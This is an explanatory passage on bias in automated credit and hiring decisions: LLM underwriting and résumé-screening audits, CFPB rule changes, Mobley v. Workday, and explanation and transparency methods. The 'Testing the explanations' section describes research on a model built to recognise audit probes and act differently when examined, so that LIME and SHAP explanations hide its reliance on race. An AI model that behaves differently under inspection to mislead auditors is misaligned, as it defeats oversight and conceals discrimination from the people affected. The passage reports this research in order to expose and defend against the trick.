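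Blattner and Nelson then looked for the source of the noise. Training a separate model for each group made little difference, and neither did giving minority borrowers more weight in training, even with machine learning and hundreds of inputs. This suggests that the main cause was not a scoring formula that suited the majority better. About half of the gap in accuracy came from what the credit files contained, such as few loans, a short history, past defaults or only one type of credit. The rest was concentrated among people with no record of default. Blattner and Nelson attributed it partly to differences in how defaults are reported and partly to some groups' defaults being harder to predict.

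A fairness constraint can't fix this. A lender could lower its threshold for the second group until approval rates were equal, but it still wouldn't know which of these applicants would repay. It would lend to more people who default and keep refusing some who would repay. When Blattner and Nelson simulated equally precise scores for everyone, the gap in approval rates shrank by about half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants went to people whom it had been inefficient to refuse. The simulation left out interest rates and did not test any particular way of getting better data. Rent payment records are one obvious source. Without new data the problem persists, because people who are refused credit don't build up the history that would help them get it later.

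### Language models as underwriters

General-purpose language models have not been trained on a lender's records. Bowen, Price and colleagues tested several such models in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024). They took 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, varying the applicant's race and credit score. They asked the models whether to approve each loan and what interest rate to charge.

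The models recommended refusing Black applicants more often than otherwise identical white applicants, and charging them higher interest rates. At a credit score of 640, they recommended approving white applicants about 95 percent of the time and Black applicants less than 80 percent of the time. In the main test, a Black applicant needed a score about 120 points higher than a white applicant's to have the same chance of approval. Instructing the models to use no bias eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates by about 60 percent.

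The developers have since replaced these models, which date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures don't describe current systems. The applications also stated each person's race, which a lender could leave out. They could not reveal discrimination through proxies, and neither could the paired records that Diakopoulos proposed for testing government systems. The added instruction might therefore not reduce that kind of discrimination.

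### Apple Card and Earnest

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple Card, a credit card issued by Goldman Sachs, had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak reported a similar difference, and many people concluded that the algorithm was sexist. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated and examined the bank's data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state.

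In March 2021 the department reported that it had found no violation of fair-lending law, and that women and men with similar credit histories had generally received similar results. The bank assessed each person separately, although many couples had assumed that spouses who share their finances should get the same terms. Someone who mainly uses a card on a spouse's account may have a much thinner credit file than the spouse. The department criticised the bank's customer service and its poor explanations of its decisions. One couple's credit limits could not have shown whether the bank discriminated. The department's finding also did not show that the credit files themselves were fair to women, because it compared people whose files were already similar.

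Massachusetts reached a different result with Earnest, a student-loan company that agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the state's attorney general, Andrea Campbell. She said that one of Earnest's models had used the average default rate at each applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that the company had not tested its models for such effects. She also objected to a rule that automatically rejected applicants who were not US citizens or permanent residents.

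The college default rate shows why such inputs are contentious. Two graduates might have the same salary, savings and payment record, but the first went to a college where 4 percent of borrowers default and the second to one where 14 percent do. The second graduate gets a worse score because of other people's behaviour. Hertweck and her co-authors thought that borrowers, unlike coins, could make this complaint. The input may still improve predictions, so accuracy alone can't determine whether a lender should use it. The settlement required Earnest to test its models and report to the state, but no court ruled on the allegations.

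### The effects test

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 at first covered only sex and marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, age, religion and other traits. Regulation B, which spells out how lenders must comply, recognised disparate impact from 1977 as the "effects test", which worked as it did in employment law. Suppose a lender uses college default rates in its model and approves 60 percent of white applicants and 45 percent of Black ones. The lender could defend this gap by showing that the rates help to predict default. A claimant could still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, such as a model that omits the rates, is almost as accurate and narrows the gap from 15 points to 8.

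The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, removed the effects test in a rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July. This was part of a wider federal retreat from disparate impact. The regulation now states that the Act does not provide for the test. It still prohibits lenders from treating people differently because of race, or from choosing a neutral input as a proxy in order to disadvantage a group. In the example, the claimant would therefore have to prove why the lender chose college default rates. That is difficult when a developer has given a model hundreds of inputs and kept those that predicted default.

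According to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and stopped lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes. A separate rule in May removed prices and reasons for refusal from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans, which will make it harder for outsiders to study those loans the way Bartlett and colleagues studied mortgages.

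The Bureau's main argument is that the Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits but doesn't refer to consequences. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under two other laws that do, the age discrimination law ("otherwise adversely affect") and the Fair Housing Act ("otherwise make unavailable"). National Association of Consumer Advocates' *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025), which opposed the change, sets out this comparison. The Bureau considers the legislative history behind the old regulation a poor substitute for such wording. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) reports that the Bureau also argued that the disparate-impact test might push lenders to balance their decisions by race, which could violate the Constitution's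 guarantee of equal protection.

Opponents reply that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the case that established disparate impact in employment. But that phrase comes from the Court's opinion, and the employment law the Court was interpreting does contain "otherwise adversely affect", which weakens this reply.

Their historical argument is stronger. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) points out that the Senate report on the 1976 amendments cited *Griggs*, and that the Federal Reserve Board wrote the effects test into the regulation the next year. Eight federal bodies endorsed the test in 1994, and Congress has since amended the Act without removing it. Bills to limit the Act to intentional discrimination failed in 1995 and 1997, though bills fail for many reasons. The outcome may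 depend on how much weight judges give this history when the text is disputed. Judges do not have to defer to the Bureau, because the Supreme Court ended that form of deference in 2024.

### The lawsuits and the states

Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the Bureau received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed. The Bureau adopted it almost unchanged. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington, D.C., on 27 May. They also argue that the 32-day comment period was too short, that the Bureau's cost-benefit analysis was inadequate, and that its acting director, Russell Vought, holds the post unlawfully. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, sell fair-lending analysis and say they have lost work because lenders are cutting back on it. That would be an early effect of the rule, but both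 firms have an interest in the outcome.

On 29 October, the civil rights organisation National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed a second suit, in federal court in Massachusetts (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). They challenge all three parts of the April rule.

The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, so mortgage borrowers can bring them even if the rule survives. Claims about credit cards, car loans and student loans will depend more on state law. In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs in the October suit, lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. On the day the Bureau published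 its rule, New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that a credit decision with a disparate impact may be unlawful in the state.

New Jersey has gone furthest in the opposite direction from the Bureau, and its rule is also in court. In December 2025 the state adopted a detailed disparate-impact regulation that covers home lending and, according to state officials, automated loan decisions. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued on 3 September 2026. Romero (2026) reported in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* that the association says claimants can rely on national or census figures instead of data on a lender's own applicants, and need not show that a gap is statistically meaningful. The association also says that home lenders must prove that no less discriminatory method was available, a burden that normally falls on the claimant. It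 argues that the safest way to comply would be to consider race when lending, which federal law forbids.

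## What happened when algorithms came to screen job applicants?

Software can choose who sees a job advertisement, compare applicants' résumés with the job description, and score their recorded answers to interview questions. More than 80 percent of US employers use AI tools in hiring, according to surveys cited in a Reuters report published by Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Employers rarely have a record of who was a good hire that is as clear as a lender's record of who repaid, so hiring software often learns from employers' past choices or matches one text against another.

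### Who sees the advertisement

An employer that advertises on Facebook chooses an audience, but Facebook decides which members of that audience see the ad. For *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) spent more than $8,500 on ads to study that decision. Whenever a user's page has room for an ad, Facebook holds an auction based on each advertiser's bid and the ad's predicted relevance to that user.

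Suppose a timber company will pay $1 for each click on its ad, and the platform predicts that 2 percent of men and 1 percent of women will click. Showing the ad once is then worth 2 cents for a man and 1 cent for a woman. If a rival ad is worth 1.5 cents for everybody, the timber ad wins every auction for men and loses every auction for women, even though the company asked to reach both.

Ali and colleagues ran job ads with identical target audiences and found that the ads reached very different groups of people. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90 percent male and 72 percent white for lumber jobs, 85 percent female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75 percent Black for jobs at taxi companies. When the researchers ran the same ad with different budgets, men made up over 55 percent of the audience at the lowest budget and under 45 percent at the highest, probably because other advertisers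 bid more to reach women.

Sweeney could not tell whether Google or the advertiser had caused the disparity in arrest ads. Ali and colleagues placed their own ads on Facebook, so they could rule out the advertiser as the cause. They made some images more than 98 percent transparent, so that users saw only a white square. Facebook still delivered these ads differently depending on the hidden picture. Users could not have been reacting to the picture, so Facebook's software had probably classified it and predicted who would be interested.

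These results come from the researchers' own ads, and some of the skew might reflect who is qualified for each job. Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann tested this possibility in 2021 by advertising pairs of jobs that need the same qualifications. One pair was delivery driving for Domino's, whose drivers are mostly men, and for Instacart, whose drivers are more often women. On Facebook, men made up a larger share of the audience for the Domino's ad than for the Instacart ad, while on LinkedIn there was no significant difference. Facebook had already agreed in a lawsuit settlement to stop advertisers from targeting job ads by age or sex, but that did not change how Facebook itself chose who saw them. In 2022 its parent company, Meta, agreed with the Department of Justice to build a system that would reduce such gaps in housing ads, and said it would extend the system to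 job and credit ads.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

The best-known failure in résumé screening became public in October 2018, when Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting program. A team had begun building it in 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. The program learned from résumés sent to the company over ten years, mostly by men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the program was not rating candidates for software jobs in a gender-neutral way.

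Amazon's program marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon's engineers made the program neutral to particular words, but they could not rule out that it would use other proxies for gender. The company disbanded the team by early 2017.

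People who knew the project told Reuters anonymously that recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone, while Amazon said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The Reuters report shows how a model can learn a preference for men, but not that any woman was denied a job because of it. The tool also often recommended unqualified people, so it would have been a poor recruiting tool even without the bias.

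### Changing only the name

To measure discrimination by human recruiters, economists send employers pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Any consistent difference in replies must therefore come from the name. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published the classic experiment, in which applicants with distinctively white names got 50 percent more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Patrick Kline and colleagues later sent about 83,000 applications to large US companies and found a gap of 2.1 points.

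Researchers have since given such résumés to language models, and their results conflict. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a program can measure how closely a résumé matches a job description. The models favored names associated with white people in 85 percent of tests. They favored men's names in 52 percent and women's in 11 percent, with no clear difference in the rest.

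Most other studies ask a chatbot-style model for a score or a decision. Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) had models score about 361,000 résumés and found higher scores for women but lower scores for Black men. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, found moderate race and gender disparities. The disparities changed little when the researchers varied the application materials or the task description.

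In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that language models showed almost no bias in simple hiring tests when told not to discriminate. The researchers kept that instruction and added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

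The most systematic comparison is *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), which followed Kline's experiment closely. It gave 14 models the same 24,024 pairs of profiles for real entry-level jobs and asked for a one-word answer on whether to advance each candidate to a phone screen. It tested 13 of them for a preference between men and women as well. The table shows four of the models:

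| Model | Racial gap | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 points in favour of white names | 1.92 points in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80 points in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 points in favour of Black names | 2.12 points in favour of women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that significantly favoured white names, and the only one that significantly favoured men. All the later models either favoured Black names or showed no clear racial gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first reversed the older bias and then moved models towards neutrality. This is plausible, but the panel has only one model from before 2024, so it can't show that older models generally favoured white men.

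### What an average gap can hide

Names can matter often even when the gap is small, because pairs that favor the white-named candidate and pairs that favor the Black-named one offset each other in the calculation. With GPT-3.5-turbo, Gao and colleagues found that only the white-named candidate advanced in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. They divided the difference of 510 by all 24,024 pairs to get the gap of 2.12 points.

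Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of 3.01 points in favour of Black names, but the two candidates got different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15 percent of the total. These figures imply that the Black-named candidate won about 2,180 of these pairs and the white-named one about 1,460. Most of these differences cancel out in the average, but in each of these pairs a candidate did better or worse because of a name.

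In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) found a similar instability in the summaries a model might write for a recruiter. They had four models produce nearly a million summaries of invented résumés, changing only the name. The factual sentences stayed largely the same, but the sentence judging the applicant's fit for the job sometimes changed. No group consistently gained or lost. In a simulation where another model read the summaries, these small differences in wording made hiring decisions less stable. An audit that compares only group averages, as the four-fifths rule does, could miss this instability.

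### Why the studies disagree

The results differ partly because the studies tested different models, but the task also matters. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate a salary for each applicant. They made twelve versions of 2,484 résumés, with the same work history, education and skills, for men and women from six racial or ethnic groups. Every model estimated higher average salaries for men, by 1 to 2.8 percent, or roughly $600 to $1,700 a year on a salary of $60,000. One of the five was a DeepSeek model, though DeepSeek-V3.1 had favoured women in Gao's test. An employer that checked only who gets an interview could therefore miss a bias in pay.

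The salary gap came partly from how the applicants were described. Keita and colleagues had used words such as "decisive" for the men and "empathetic" for the women, because people often describe applicants that way. They then tested the effect of these descriptions separately from that of names, titles and pronouns, using 300 résumés. A man's name, title and pronouns raised the salary estimate in three of four models in the role of an ordinary recruiter, but in only one in the role of a senior expert. The stereotypically male descriptions raised it every time. Where the effect of the name, title and pronouns was clear, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap.

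The wording of the request can also change the result. Haozhe An and colleagues (2024) asked models to write emails telling applicants whether they had the job. The models accepted white applicants more often than Hispanic ones, but acceptance rates varied across 820 versions of the request. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 résumés with six answer formats, including pass or fail, a numerical score and a choice between two candidates. It found little or no bias by name, including for Indian surnames associated with legally protected castes. But when a model had to choose between two candidates, their order significantly affected its choice. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail answers did.

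What a test finds also depends on which résumés it compares. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with names against identical ones without. Adding a name, whether a man's or a woman's, lowered one model's score for an underqualified candidate and raised another model's score for a well-qualified one. A test that only compared men with women would have missed both effects. The wording of the job advertisement can also have an effect. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs Applied to Recruitment* (2026) had six models play job seekers and rate their interest in a post. When the ad used subtly exclusionary language, the ratings were lowest when the models played Black applicants.

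An employer therefore has to test the model it uses, with its own instructions, job descriptions and answer format, rather than rely on a published result for "language models". It has to test again when any of these changes.

Removing names isn't enough to prevent bias, because a résumé contains other clues to race. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of an alumni network, either at a historically Black college such as Morehouse or at a mostly white university such as Emory. Language models could still infer race and become biased. When prompted to explain their decisions, they produced neutral-sounding reasons.

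Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed the model's internal calculations. As a model reads a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. They averaged the activations for texts about white people and for texts about Black people, and the difference between the two averages gave them a direction that tracks race. When the model read a new résumé, they shifted its activations along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups. If the white average were 3 and the Black average −1, every résumé would get a value of 1. They did the same for sex. The gaps in interview rates typically fell below 1 percentage point and always stayed below 2.5, with little loss of general ability in most of the models. However, the method requires access to the model's internals, which an employer renting a commercial model usually doesn't have.

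### Interviews and other assessments

Applicants who pass the résumé stage may have to answer questions on video, play computer games or complete a questionnaire. In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2020), Manish Raghavan, Solon Barocas, Jon Kleinberg and Karen Levy examined what 18 vendors of such assessments said publicly about their products. A vendor might have an employer's current staff take the assessment, then train a model to recognise applicants who respond like the staff the employer rated highest. The model carries over any bias in those ratings.

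Of the 18 vendors Raghavan and colleagues studied, 15 mentioned bias, but only seven discussed compliance with discrimination law or the effects of their own assessments on different groups. Some said that if a model failed the four-fifths rule, they retrained it without the inputs most closely linked to the protected attribute. This can even out selection rates, but it doesn't show that the assessment predicts who will do the job well. The researchers could compare the vendors' claims with the law but could not test the products. New York City has since required independent bias audits of some hiring tools.

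There is much less evidence on the interview scores than on résumés. In 2021, reporters at the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested a program from the start-up Retorio that inferred personality from video. An actress's scores changed when she put on glasses or a headscarf, and adding a bookshelf to a video's background also changed the result. None of these changes should affect a measure of personality, though these were journalists' experiments on only one product.

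HireVue, a large vendor of video interviews, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces. The company said its analysis of applicants' words had improved so much that the visual data added little. The change removed one questionable input, but a program that scores speech depends on an accurate transcript, and speech recognition makes more mistakes with some accents than with others.

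### Do recruiters correct the software?

Vendors often point out that a recruiter makes the final decision, which protects applicants only if the recruiter notices when the software is wrong. Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose candidates with help from a simulated AI that favoured one race. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that participants chose the favoured candidates up to 90 percent of the time, but chose from all groups at equal rates without AI. This is probably close to the worst case, because the competing candidates had similar qualifications and participants had little reason to overrule the recommendation.

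The effect also depends on the software. *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022) asked people to pick candidates for various occupations from short biographies, with help from different programs. More accurate programs improved people's choices, but some programs reduced gender bias in the joint decisions and others increased it. According to *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), an earlier experiment found that recruiters trusted a human expert's recommendation more than an AI's.

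More human discretion does not always improve hiring. Roy and colleagues cite research by Mitchell Hoffman and others, which found that managers who made more exceptions to job test recommendations hired employees who left sooner. Recruiters who overrule the software may be correcting its bias or acting on their own biases. An employer can find out which only by recording these decisions and checking how they affect each group.

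### Mobley v. Workday

The broadest legal challenge to hiring software began in 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells employers software for collecting and screening applications. Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and every employer rejected him. He alleges that Workday's tools discriminate by race, age and disability. No court has decided whether they do. The rulings so far concern only which claims can go ahead and who can join the suit.

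Workday does not hire people for its customers, so Mobley needed a legal theory under which a vendor could be liable. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because he had not shown that Workday was an employment agency, as Law and the Workplace (2024) reports. That July she accepted a different theory, that Workday may be liable as the employers' agent if they hand over to it their usual task of rejecting candidates or advancing them to an interview. By contrast, she said, a company that makes a spreadsheet is not liable when an employer uses it to sort applicants by age, because the employer alone chooses the criterion.

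In May 2025 Lin let the age claim go ahead as a collective action, a group lawsuit that people have to choose to join. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers applicants aged 40 and over whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. One of Workday's tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a résumé with those in the job posting and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

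Workday objected that its software does not recommend anyone and that employers can switch the AI features off. Lin replied that a "low" score could count as a refusal to recommend, and that the group included only people whose applications had gone through the AI. In her view, they all shared the question of whether the system disadvantages older applicants. The standard at this stage is low, however. The plaintiffs needed only substantial allegations that their cases were similar, and the order's only direct effect was to let the court notify people that they could join. Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue.

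The federal government has retreated from disparate impact, but job applicants can still sue over it under employment law. In March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law does not allow applicants to bring such claims, HR Dive reports. In July she refused to let the company appeal immediately.

On 22 June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California law, including those of people who live and apply for jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under this law a vendor can be liable for its own conduct, whether or not the employer is liable. She also kept a claim that the software uses signs of illness, such as medical leave, as proxies for disability. She dismissed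 a claim of bias against Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission. Workday told Reuters that the allegations were false, that its tools assess only qualifications and that they do not make hiring decisions.

The plaintiffs now want to sue on behalf of much larger groups, alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", much as SafeRent argued that landlords made the final decision. It says more than 11,500 organisations use its software and configure it differently, so a court would have to examine each job separately. The plaintiffs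 see Workday's reach as part of the harm, since the same tool can mark down the same person at many employers.

Workday also argues that, for the overwhelming majority of people who joined the case, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. It adds that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This weakens any inference from individual stories, but it doesn't show that the tools are fair, because most applications fail anyway. Showing that would require comparing how older and younger applicants with similar qualifications fared when the tools were on.

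The plaintiffs have not produced one. According to Workday, their expert did not analyse age because the data they had obtained did not include it. They had asked for more, but in May 2026 another judge refused to make Workday hand over its own bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that she also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because it had no legal right to demand the data from those customers.

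Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. She will examine the evidence more closely than she did in 2025. If she breaks up the age group, its members would have to sue Workday individually.

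## What does transparency reveal, and to whom?

The sociologist Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine 'thinks': Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms* gives three reasons why people may be unable to understand an automated decision. The organisation may keep its system secret. The system may be public, but written in code and mathematics that most people can't read. Or the system may combine so many inputs in such complicated ways that even its developers can't follow how it reached a result.

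| Cause of opacity | Example | What can reduce it | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The COMPAS formula, which Eric Loomis could not examine | Disclosure to the public, a court or a regulator | Whoever gets access and can interpret it |
| Lack of expertise | A published formula that a defendant's lawyer can't read | Plain-language explanations, training, expert help | Applicants, lawyers, journalists |
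| Complexity | A model that combines hundreds of decision trees | A simpler model, or a method that summarises what the model does | Developers and auditors, and through them the people affected |

A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for the others. If a lender published the code of a model with hundreds of decision trees, the model would no longer be secret, but a specialist could read every line without learning why the lender refused a particular applicant. A letter explaining the refusal in plain words would help that applicant, but not a regulator looking for disparate impact. *Transparent to whom*, by Jakko Kemper and Daan Kolkman, concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience, which is close to what Bovens meant by a forum.

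### Datasheets, model cards and registers

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, like the ones manufacturers supply with electronic components. The datasheet would record why someone collected the data, which people it covers, where the labels came from and which uses to avoid. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a similar document for models, the model card, which states what a model is for and how well it works for different groups.

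The usefulness of such a document depends on what it reports. A model card for the health-care software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied could have shown hospitals that the software predicted cost and not illness. But a card that reported only how accurately the software predicted cost would have shown similar results for Black and white patients, and hospitals might have taken this as evidence of fairness.

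Developers often omit awkward information from model cards. Weixin Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and reported in 2024 that most described the model's training, but far fewer had anything under limitations, evaluation or environmental impact.

Public registers list algorithms that governments use. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened registers in 2020, and Britain later required its central government departments to publish records of their tools. In November 2024 *The Guardian* reported that no Whitehall department had registered an AI system since the requirement began, though the government published a batch of records soon afterwards. A government may therefore be using algorithms that its departments haven't registered.

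Many organisations now build on foundation models, large general-purpose models that other companies supply. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 suppliers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and the effects of that use. An employer that screens résumés with such a model usually can't find out what data the model was trained on.

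Scores fell partly because the researchers added new companies and set stricter criteria for several indicators, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains. But some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but withheld them in 2025. Scores also depend on effort, since companies that prepared their own reports for the index did considerably better.

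Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that developers increasingly share information privately rather than publicly, and that voluntary commitments and recent laws encourage this. Private disclosure can suit a regulator who needs to see trade secrets to do a proper inspection, but it doesn't inform job applicants or journalists.

### Three ways to explain one decision

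Documents describe a system in general, but a refused applicant wants to know about her own case. The most direct solution is an interpretable model, one simple enough for people to follow. Suppose a lender gives 2 points for each missed payment in the past two years and 1 point if the loan exceeds a third of the applicant's yearly income, and refuses anyone with 4 or more points. An applicant with two missed payments and a large loan has 5 points. If one of the missed payments was recorded in error, she can work out that she should have scored 3 and received the loan.

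The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should rely on models that people can understand directly. An explanation added to a complex model afterwards can only approximate it, because an exact explanation would make the model unnecessary. The two-variable formula that predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS supports Rudin's argument. But complex models predict much better on images and text, and even a lender may lose some accuracy by giving them up.

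A counterfactual explanation tells a person what would have changed the result, for example "You would have got the loan if your debts had been $3,000 lower." A program finds this by altering the applicant's record, looking for the smallest change that would reverse the model's decision. The lender can keep the model secret. But $5,000 more income or a smaller loan might also have been enough, and the lender chooses which to mention. The explanation also doesn't address whether the lender's rule is fair. If a model penalises an applicant for other people's defaults at her college, as Massachusetts alleged Earnest's did, the counterfactual is that she should have gone to a different college. She can't act on this, though it might give her grounds to object.

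Shapley values divide a score among the inputs that produced it. They are named after Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 worked out how to share a team's winnings among its members. Suppose the average applicant scores 50 and a higher score is better. For one applicant, knowing income alone gives a score of 60, knowing debt alone gives 40, and knowing both gives 45. The effect of each input depends on which one comes first, so the method averages over both orders:

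| Order | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debt | 50 to 60, or +10 | 60 to 45, or −15 |
| Debt first, then income | 40 to 45, or +5 | 50 to 40, or −10 |
| Average | **+7.5** | **−12.5** |

The two averages add up to −5, exactly the gap between her score and the average applicant's. Ten inputs can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so programs such as SHAP, the best known, usually estimate the values or use shortcuts.

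To find out how many points she would gain by paying off her debt, someone has to run the model again with the new figure, because the −12.5 doesn't measure that gain. The values also depend on choices the applicant never sees. To get a score from income alone, an analyst has to fill in the missing debt, using either the debts of all applicants or only those of people with similar incomes. If people with high incomes tend to borrow more, the two methods give different answers.

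### Testing the explanations

A company can also make an explanation misleading on purpose. SHAP and a similar method, LIME, examine a model by feeding it altered versions of a person's record and measuring how the output changes. Many of these altered records look nothing like a real person's. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a model that could detect the difference. It classified real defendants in the COMPAS data by race alone but used an irrelevant input for artificial records. The explanations then tended to give the irrelevant input as the main reason. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence, but an auditor could detect this particular trick more simply by comparing the model's decisions for Black and white defendants, which would show the disparity.

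Explanations can conflict even when nobody is trying to mislead. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found in 2022 that popular explanation methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most for the same prediction, and that data scientists chose between them by rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) reports that no method was the most accurate across all the conditions in its benchmark. It warns against choosing a method by reputation, because its explanation may be plausible but wrong. A lender could also choose the method that gives the reasons that look best for the lender.

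Even an accurate explanation may not help people notice a model's mistakes. In experiments with a total of 3,800 participants, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its estimates, but they were worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because the extra detail distracted them. In experiments by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in 2021, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

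Explanations are more useful when they make an answer easy to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI's help and found that explanations reduced blind trust when checking the AI's route took much less effort than solving the maze. A loan officer can't easily check a model's prediction this way, because a list of Shapley values doesn't show whether the applicant would repay.

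### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The current rule, quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*, requires specific reasons, and a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the lender must give the actual reasons even if their connection with creditworthiness is unclear, as with the age of the applicant's car. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without saying that she has lived at her address too briefly.

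The interpretation also lets lenders choose how to identify the main reasons. One method compares the applicant's points on each factor with those of people who only just passed, and another compares them with those of all applicants. With invented numbers, the two can produce different answers:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
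| Payment history | 35 | 40 (5 short) | 58 (23 short) |
| Amounts owed | 12 | 30 (18 short) | 32 (20 short) |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 20 (5 short) | 21 (6 short) |

Her main problem is the amount she owes according to the first method, and her payment history according to the second. The first is more useful to her because it shows how she differs from people who got the loan.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB took the position that a lender can't withhold specific reasons for a credit decision because its algorithm is too complicated to explain. The Bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents on its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The regulation still requires lenders to give the actual reasons, but the Bureau no longer spells out how this applies to complex models.

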